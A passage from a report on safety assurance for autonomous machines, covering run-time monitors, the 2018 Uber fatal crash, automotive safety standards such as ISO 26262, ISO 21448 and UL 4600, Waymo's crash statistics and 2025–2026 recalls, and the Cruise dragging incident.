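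Designers can avoid some of this by using a sensor that measures distance without recognising anything. A laser scanner can stop the robot for any object within 2.6 metres, whether or not it is a person. But the robot will also stop for a hanging plastic sheet. If it speeds up as gently as it brakes, each needless stop loses at least 2 seconds, so a hundred an hour would waste more than 5 percent of its working time. Recognising the sheet as harmless would avoid those stops, but then safety would again depend on recognition.

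The early X-62A flights largely avoided this problem. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The X-62A took a first step towards real perception in April 2026, when an infrared sensor tracked a live T-38 training jet and a learned controller used the data to fly 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

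The intercepts show that a learned controller can fly on live sensor data. They give little evidence about collision avoidance, because Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, does not report how often the sensor lost the target or tracked something that wasn't there. Anyone designing a collision monitor around this sensor would need both rates. The monitor would also need distance measurements, but an infrared sensor of this kind detects heat and does not measure distance directly. The next upgrade will add a radar.

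### What published guarantees assume

Researchers often leave such conditions unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, including 25 on run-time assurance, in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and gave each assumption one or more subject labels. Of these labels, 53.8 percent concerned the mathematical model, such as whether it describes the real machine accurately, and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing and perception.

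Assumptions about neural networks were also rare, even though these networks are now common in such systems. Many of the safety guarantees held only if the system started within a stated set of conditions. The robot's guarantee is one of these. It fails if someone switches on the monitor when the robot is already 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second.

The percentages describe how researchers write, so they don't measure how often deployed systems fail. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too few papers on perception, and that authors may have left out assumptions to save space. They may also have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad label for how a model simplifies reality. But a proof that leaves out sensor errors usually treats the measurements as correct, so an engineer who relies on it has to check that they are.

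One paper in the survey did state its sensing assumption exactly. Its guarantee holds as long as no more than *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. For the robot, which checks the distance every tenth of a second, each missing measurement adds 0.2 metres of travel. If up to three in a row can be missing, the monitor has to act at 3.2 metres instead of 2.6.

Li and colleagues want researchers to state such conditions and report how the guarantee changes as those conditions worsen. The robot's brakes matter even more than its missing readings. On a wet floor that halves its braking power, the basic stopping distance rises from 2.4 metres to 4.4, so a monitor still set for a dry floor would act too late.

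## The 2018 Uber crash and the safety standards for road vehicles

A self-driving car on public roads has to deal with the perception problem, which the early X-62A flights largely avoided. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, yet the car neither braked hard nor steered away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

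The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added radars, cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). Uber's software combined the sensor data, classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown object, and predicted where it would go. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was travelling at about the speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The woman was crossing from left to right where there was no crosswalk.

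| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
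| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its repeated changes of class made the error worse. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was walking across the road. An unknown object had no goal, so without earlier positions the software treated it as standing still.

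Even if the software had correctly classified her as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far for that, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed the car to pause for one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but no alarm sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently.

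The pause made only a small difference to the impact speed, because Uber had also limited how hard and how suddenly the car could brake. Its deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to reach that level. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. By a rough calculation, braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 to about 35 miles per hour. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change, braking at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 miles per hour. Most of the time available to save her had already passed while the software kept restarting its prediction.

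The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and looked down from about six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start braking in time. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing causes. It also cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails.

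### A crash without a fault

The NTSB wrote in its preliminary findings that the self-driving system was "operating normally" and had given no fault messages (Connecticut Public, 2018). The final report also records no sensor or system failures, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. A system's own log can miss a fault, but the way Uber designed the software explains each step of the crash without one.

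This was a functional insufficiency, since Uber's software was not designed to handle people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber had reason to expect the problem, because its operators regularly met such pedestrians and its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for this.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. At 11.2 miles per loop, that is about 560,000 miles, or about one five-hundredth of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. This was far too little driving to learn much about the risk of fatal crashes, though the number of trips may have made the route seem well tested.

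The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of the woman's movement. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at almost exactly 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. However, in a British test with a real car and a dummy, the system also either avoided the dummy or slowed the car greatly. Uber had removed the kind of independent safeguard that the Air Force relied on in the X-62A.

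### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Four standards now deal with different parts of this failure. The current editions at the start of 2026 were ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), ISO 21448 (first edition, 2022), ISO/PAS 8800 (first edition, 2024) and UL 4600 (third edition, 2023). Only ISO 26262 existed at the time of the crash, and it was then in its first edition. ISO has been preparing a third.

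ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. It is written for production vehicles, so Uber's test car was outside its formal scope. To set an ASIL, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. If a car fails to brake for a person on a city street, the first two ratings are the highest possible, so the ASIL depends on controllability. The hazard is ASIL B if at least 99 percent of drivers could prevent the injury, and ASIL D if fewer than 90 percent could. An analyst who assumed Uber's operators would stay alert could therefore have justified a much less rigorous development process than one who had watched the videos from inside the cars.

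ISO 26262 would have required measures to protect the pedestrian detector against failed sensors, corrupted data and programming errors, with a safe response to each. It would also have required Uber to analyse the effects of switching off Volvo's braking. Uber could have met every requirement about faults and its car could still have hit the woman, because the hardware worked and the program did what its designers intended. However, an assessor could call the loss of tracking history a design error, which ISO 26262 covers, but only if keeping that history was a safety requirement.

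ISO 21448 addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 26262 leaves out. Developers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road. They must then change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for hazardous situations that nobody has yet identified.

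Under this standard, Uber would have had to test its detector and path prediction on people crossing away from crosswalks, which it already knew they did. It could then have fixed the software or driven more slowly. When Uber resumed testing, it limited its cars to 25 miles per hour, which cuts the braking distance to about a third of what it is at 45. Uber could also have foreseen that an operator might look at a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it seldom checked the videos. In autumn 2017, it nevertheless reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

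ISO 21448 requires developers to set a criterion for acceptable risk, but it does not give a single number for every vehicle. Developers must also judge when they have searched long enough for unknown hazards, and they may stop finding new ones only because they are looking in the wrong places.

### Learned components and the safety case

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of both earlier standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data, the design and testing of the model, and monitoring after release.

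For Uber's detector, this would have meant showing that the data included people pushing bicycles at night and away from crosswalks. The developers would also have had to examine how classification errors affected the rest of the car. A detector that alternates between "vehicle" and "bicycle" may do little harm if the tracker keeps the object's past positions, but the error was dangerous in Uber's car because its tracker discarded them. Developers still have to choose the performance measures and thresholds, and decide how much data is enough.

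UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, covers the safety case for the whole vehicle. Its long lists of hazards and pitfalls help developers find gaps in their argument, but it does not set a minimum level of performance on the road. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) place it among approaches that set high-level objectives and let developers choose how to meet them.

The weakest claim in a safety case for the Tempe tests would have been that the operator would take over in time. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend writing down "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim, and answering each one. The fact that 18 operators were caught with phones would have been a strong defeater. Uber could have answered it with two measures it introduced after the crash: a second operator and a camera that raised an alarm when the operator looked away. But assessors may disagree about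 whether such an answer is good enough, and UL 4600 does not provide a way to settle this. The standard is also meant mainly for finished vehicles that need no human supervision. For road tests, the NTSB pointed to separate guidance published in 2015 by the engineering body SAE, which covers operator training and the choice of routes.

### From a hazard to a tested requirement

The standards call for an argument about the learned component but mostly leave developers to decide how to construct that argument. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for doing so. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method's six stages on a stop sign detector.

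The first stage starts from a hazard of the whole vehicle, which is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. Engineers decide how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing it with a careful human driver. From the number of signs it will pass, they work out the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. They then consider how many camera frames the rest of the system needs to register a sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop. In the example, this leads to three requirements:

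- The detector must find any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1 percent in each frame.
- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

If the 95 percent is an average over all signs, a detector could pass while never detecting one sign in twenty. The requirement protects people at the junction only if it applies to each sign separately. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would allow up to 360 false signs an hour, so later software has to filter out brief detections.

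In the second stage, developers translate these requirements into measures that suit machine learning. Paterson and colleagues require an average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many signs the detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detector could meet this threshold and still fail the original requirement of 95 percent, for example if it found only 90 percent of the signs but never gave a false alarm. Paterson and colleagues therefore want developers to justify the threshold by showing that the original requirements hold.

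The third stage concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They also find too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones. Accurate labels are hard to guarantee. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first 81 percent of the time.

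In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models, select one that balances missed signs against false alarms, and record the reasons for their choices. In the fifth, they verify it on data kept away from the people who trained it, with extra examples of difficult conditions. They might add artificial fog until the score drops below 0.90, then check whether fog that thick occurs where the car will drive. In the last stage, they put the model into the car. The car's computer may need a compressed version with less precise numbers, so they repeat the tests on that computer. They also plan how to detect, during use, that conditions no longer match their assumptions. The evidence from each stage supports one part of the safety case.

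A similar analysis of the Tempe car shows why the method starts with the whole vehicle. From 45 miles per hour, Uber's braking limits gave a stopping distance of about 42 metres, and the one-second pause added 20 more. An engineer might have required the sensors to detect any obstacle within 65 metres. The car would have met that requirement on the night of the crash, because its radar detected the woman at about 107 metres. It also needed a requirement that the tracker keep an object's speed and direction when the system reclassified it.

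AMLAS would have prompted Uber's engineers to look for such a requirement, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins, who also work at York, acknowledge that it does not provide detailed techniques for specifying requirements for learned components. They count the crash among accidents caused by missing or misunderstood safety requirements.

### Whether a sound process means a low failure rate

Critics object that a developer can follow all these steps and still not know how often the car will fail. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to aviation's rules for software. ISO 26262 sets a target for random hardware failures, about 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D, but none for software mistakes. Paterson and colleagues report that researchers, including some of AMLAS's developers, have applied the method to pedestrian braking, wildfire alerts and the treatment of sepsis. These projects show that people can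 use AMLAS, but not that the resulting systems fail less often.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to retain objects' tracking history and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation, the new version recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The replay is good evidence that Uber had fixed this weakness, but almost no evidence of how many others remained.

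Supporters of the standards can reply that a process finds errors that test driving would take far too long to reveal. Uber had not corrected its path prediction after half a million miles of driving in Tempe, but engineers could have found the flaw quickly by reviewing what happens when an object's class changes. The newer standards also require more than a process. ISO 21448 requires developers to set validation targets, which can include a failure rate, and to test against them. Testing against a very low failure rate again requires a very large sample of driving.

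The reply is a convincing argument for requiring the process, but a completed safety case still does not measure the failure rate. The standards rely on monitoring during use for serious failures that are too rare to count before release. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold and can be collected before any crash occurs. Uber could have counted how often its software changed an object's class as the car approached, and that count might have exposed the weakness on an earlier trip.

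## Waymo's robotaxis: low crash rates and recurring failures

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is nearly 500 times the distance Uber's cars had driven on the Tempe route, about 560,000 miles, when one of them killed a pedestrian. Waymo's mileage is large enough to measure how often its cars injure people, and the rate is far below that of human drivers. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five safety recalls for errors such as passing stopped school buses and entering closed freeway lanes. Some of these errors continued after the company had issued a fix.

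### Injuries over 271 million miles

Waymo publishes crash data for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The data include every crash of the listed kinds, regardless of fault. The expected numbers are how many of these crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
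|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Waymo's cars therefore had 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Chance could have affected the second figure more because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo calculates 95 percent confidence intervals with an exact method for counts of rare, independent events. Under that method, three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. Treating the human rate as exact gives a range of about 85 to 99 percent for the reduction in serious crashes. The range for all injury crashes is narrower, at 79 to 85 percent.

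The improvement differs greatly by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It had 88 rear-end collisions, compared with 169 at the human rate, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. A robotaxi can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind, but it may also brake unexpectedly, and the published counts do not separate these cases.

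### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, which cover even light contact. In 41 percent of its collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. People seldom call the police about such minor collisions, so Waymo's main comparison uses only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment.

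The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, except freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A collision between a robotaxi and a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's total. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a benchmark that counted crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

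Waymo then adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that police never learn of 32 percent of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The 32 percent is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the comparison between cities. The reduction is 71 percent in Phoenix and 90 percent in San Francisco, mainly because the human rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies little, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Still, the overall benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase Waymo's advantage.

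Waymo's comparison leaves some differences uncorrected. The traffic estimates are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and many drive old cars. Waymo says it includes them to measure the change from current driving. Robotaxis also travel empty between rides, so sometimes there is nobody on board who could be injured. This probably explains little of the result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82 percent.

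### What other researchers accept and dispute

Insurance claims offer a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than people driving the latest cars with modern driver assistance, so older cars explain very little of the gap.

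*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless operation from 2021 to 2024 with the mix for human drivers. It uses federal crash reports from all operators of automated driving systems (ADS) and no mileage data. If driverless cars avoid intersection crashes especially well, those crashes should make up a smaller share of their total than of human drivers' total. The paper concludes that its approach and Waymo's give results in the same direction. This supports the pattern in Waymo's results but not their size, because a share of crashes does not give a rate per mile.

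The reduction in injury crashes has stayed about the same as the fleet has grown. Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, close to the figure after 271 million.

Critics mostly question how far the results apply to other conditions. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive on roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Waymo's five areas have no appreciable snow. The average also covers many versions of the software. In the four areas other than Atlanta, about 35 percent of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026, so the total is weak evidence about any single release. Waymo writes that the comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough, a judgement it makes in a safety case before each release.

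### Too few miles for a claim about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not report them separately. RAND's calculation uses a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo car, that distance would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that Waymo's death rate is no higher than the human rate.

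Any fatal crashes should be among the three in the table's first row, unless Waymo could not obtain the police report. If each of the three had killed one person, the cars' fatality rate would match RAND's rate for human drivers, although that rate also covers freeways and country roads.

The large reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is not a direct measure of deaths. Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced the crashes, and they cannot include new kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would cause.

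### Five recalls in a year

When Waymo recalls its cars, it reports a safety defect to NHTSA and corrects it, usually with a software update. The table lists the five recalls by filing date.

| Filed | What the cars did | Reported events | Vehicles | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 12 traffic citations | 3,067 | Software update in November 2025 | More passings, and a federal query |
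| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on when and where the cars drive | Final remedy still pending in May |
| 17 June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 | 3,871 | Software update in June | 11 similar events in October and November |
| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and drove on | 11 | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended | Final remedy pending |
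| 19 November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 1 collision | 4,488 | Software update completed on 6 November | Too early to tell |

### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Atlanta in autumn 2025, a Waymo car stopped for one and then drove around its front, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

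In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses, and the release changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus and make it drive on. Each part of the software worked roughly as its designers intended, but the combination was dangerous, as it had been in Uber's car.

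Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case of a car passing a bus came on 22 September. No car hit anyone while doing so. Engineers found the cause in October and replaced the software in all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. By then, at the fleet's pace of about two million miles a week, cars had driven roughly 18 million miles on the faulty version.

Waymo attributes 12 citations to this fault, while Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Some of the 19 may have had other causes.

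Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more passings in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district's total had reached 23 by late January 2026, Education Week (2026) reports, and the NTSB is investigating passings on 12 and 14 January, among others. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop giving rides when children travel to and from school.

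On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency says that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with commercial robots. The update may still have lowered the rate per mile even though the count rose, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the repaired one had been on the road for almost a year in a growing fleet. But a complete repair would have prevented the later incidents.

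### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and recognised that the road might be impassable. It slowed down but still drove in. The defect was another functional insufficiency, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes as a wrong response, since perception had worked.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This protects passengers but does not improve the cars' ability to handle floods. It depends on predicting where the water will be, and a dry month cannot show whether it works. In May, NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development.

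### A year on the freeways

According to Parks, in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures.

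On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active work zone. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The measures taken after the Phoenix events had not covered this case. Parks reports that Waymo suspended freeway service on 19 May.

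Waymo intended the June update to help its cars recognise construction zones more reliably, rank them above other hazards and slow down if they might be inside one. It also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo resumed freeway rides on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update.

Even after the remedy, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 6 November, Waymo issued another update to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

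The next day, a robotaxi encountered a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. It tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls being confused at first by the same manoeuvre, but slowing down and staying behind the police.

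California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo halted freeway rides nationwide on 18 November and filed the recall a day later.

Waymo says that none of these events caused a collision or injury. Hogan thinks a serious accident was unlikely because the cars are good at avoiding objects. That may be right, but the two freeway recalls cover only 24 events, too few to confirm it. By the rule that gives 3/*t* for failure-free hours, 24 incursions without a collision show only that fewer than about one in eight such incursions would end in a collision, even assuming the events were independent.

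### Hand signals and the November vehicle count

The other November recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car obeyed an officer directing traffic at an intersection, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. If the software dropped the instruction when the officer disappeared from view, the error resembles the one in Uber's tracker, which discarded a pedestrian's past movement whenever it changed her classification.

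The November recalls each cover 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers reports. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* repeats a figure of 3,871, which is the number in the June filing. That filing covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive on freeways. The November recalls cover both the fifth and sixth generations, and Wilkins, who quotes the closed-lane filing, also puts the number above 4,400.

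### Why a low average can hide a dangerous situation

Most of these failures do not appear in Waymo's injury statistics, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Even if they had caused injuries on city streets, the average might barely have changed.

An average gives each situation a weight equal to how often it occurs. Let *f* be the share of miles on which a rare situation arises, *r*₁ the injury rate on those miles and *r*₀ the rate on all others. The overall rate is

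(1 − *f*)*r*₀ + *fr*₁.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car encounters a stopped school bus on one mile in 100,000. It wrongly passes the bus in one encounter out of 100, and one in 20 of these passes injures a child. On the miles with a bus, the injury rate is 1/100 × 1/20 per mile, or 500 per million miles. This is about 740 times Waymo's average of 0.67, but because only one mile in 100,000 has a bus, it adds only 0.005 to that average. Over 271 million miles, the cars would encounter about 2,700 buses, wrongly pass 27 of them and injure one or two children. The reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82.1 to 82.0 percent.

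If human drivers illegally passed only one school bus in 1,000, and those passes were just as likely to hurt someone, the robotaxi in this example would be ten times as dangerous around school buses as a human driver. It would still look far safer overall. Waymo believes its real cars do better than people around school buses, but outsiders cannot check this from the crash data, which do not record how often the cars encounter a school bus.

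Failures also cluster because every car with the same software release has the same fault. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers meet a lane closure each night, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of driving into it. On a typical night, about ten will. Now replace them with 1,000 robotaxis whose software misreads one closure layout in 100. On 99 nights out of 100, no robotaxi enters the closed lane, and on the other night all 1,000 try to. The average is still ten a night, but the danger to road workers is concentrated in a single night. The real events were less extreme, though five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area.

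Shared faults also weaken the statistics. Waymo's confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions with varied causes but less reasonable for crashes caused by a fault in a new software release. If 1,000 identical cars pass the same closure safely, they provide little more evidence about other closures than one car would.

One advantage of a shared fault is that engineers can repair it in every car at once. Waymo replaced the faulty school bus software in 3,067 cars within 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. But each repair is also a new release that can introduce its own faults, as the August 2025 release did.

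Waymo had introduced that release gradually, and nearly four weeks passed before it was in wide use. None of its cars is known to have passed a stopped school bus in that time, which would not be surprising with the invented numbers above. A company needs about 300 encounters with stopped buses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in one encounter out of 100. At one bus per 100,000 miles, that takes 30 million miles, or 15 weeks for the whole fleet at its 2025 pace. A staged rollout that counts only miles can therefore miss such a fault at every stage. Waymo could reach 300 encounters much sooner by sending test cars, with a driver ready to brake, to places where school buses stop.

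## Who approves a driverless car: permits, type approval and recalls

In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways but still let it carry passengers in the cities. Three years earlier, the state had barred Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, from running driverless cars anywhere in the state. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

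The car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there, according to an investigation by the engineering firm Exponent, described in Carrier Management (2024). Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. This is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in a busy lane is a hazard, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car.

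Cruise states that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that Cruise meant to show officials the whole video but that connection problems sometimes prevented this, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise staff never mentioned the dragging aloud and left officials to notice it in the video. The firm still criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions.

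Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Cruise's chief executive resigned and that the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff. Cruise never regained its California permit to operate cars without a human driver. In late 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, though it still uses the technology in its driver assistance system.

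### California's ladder of permits

California issues permits for three successive stages: testing with a trained driver at the wheel, testing without one, and deployment, when a company may charge passengers. Robotaxi companies also need approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit for the first stage and six had received one for the second, but Waymo was the only robotaxi company with a deployment permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

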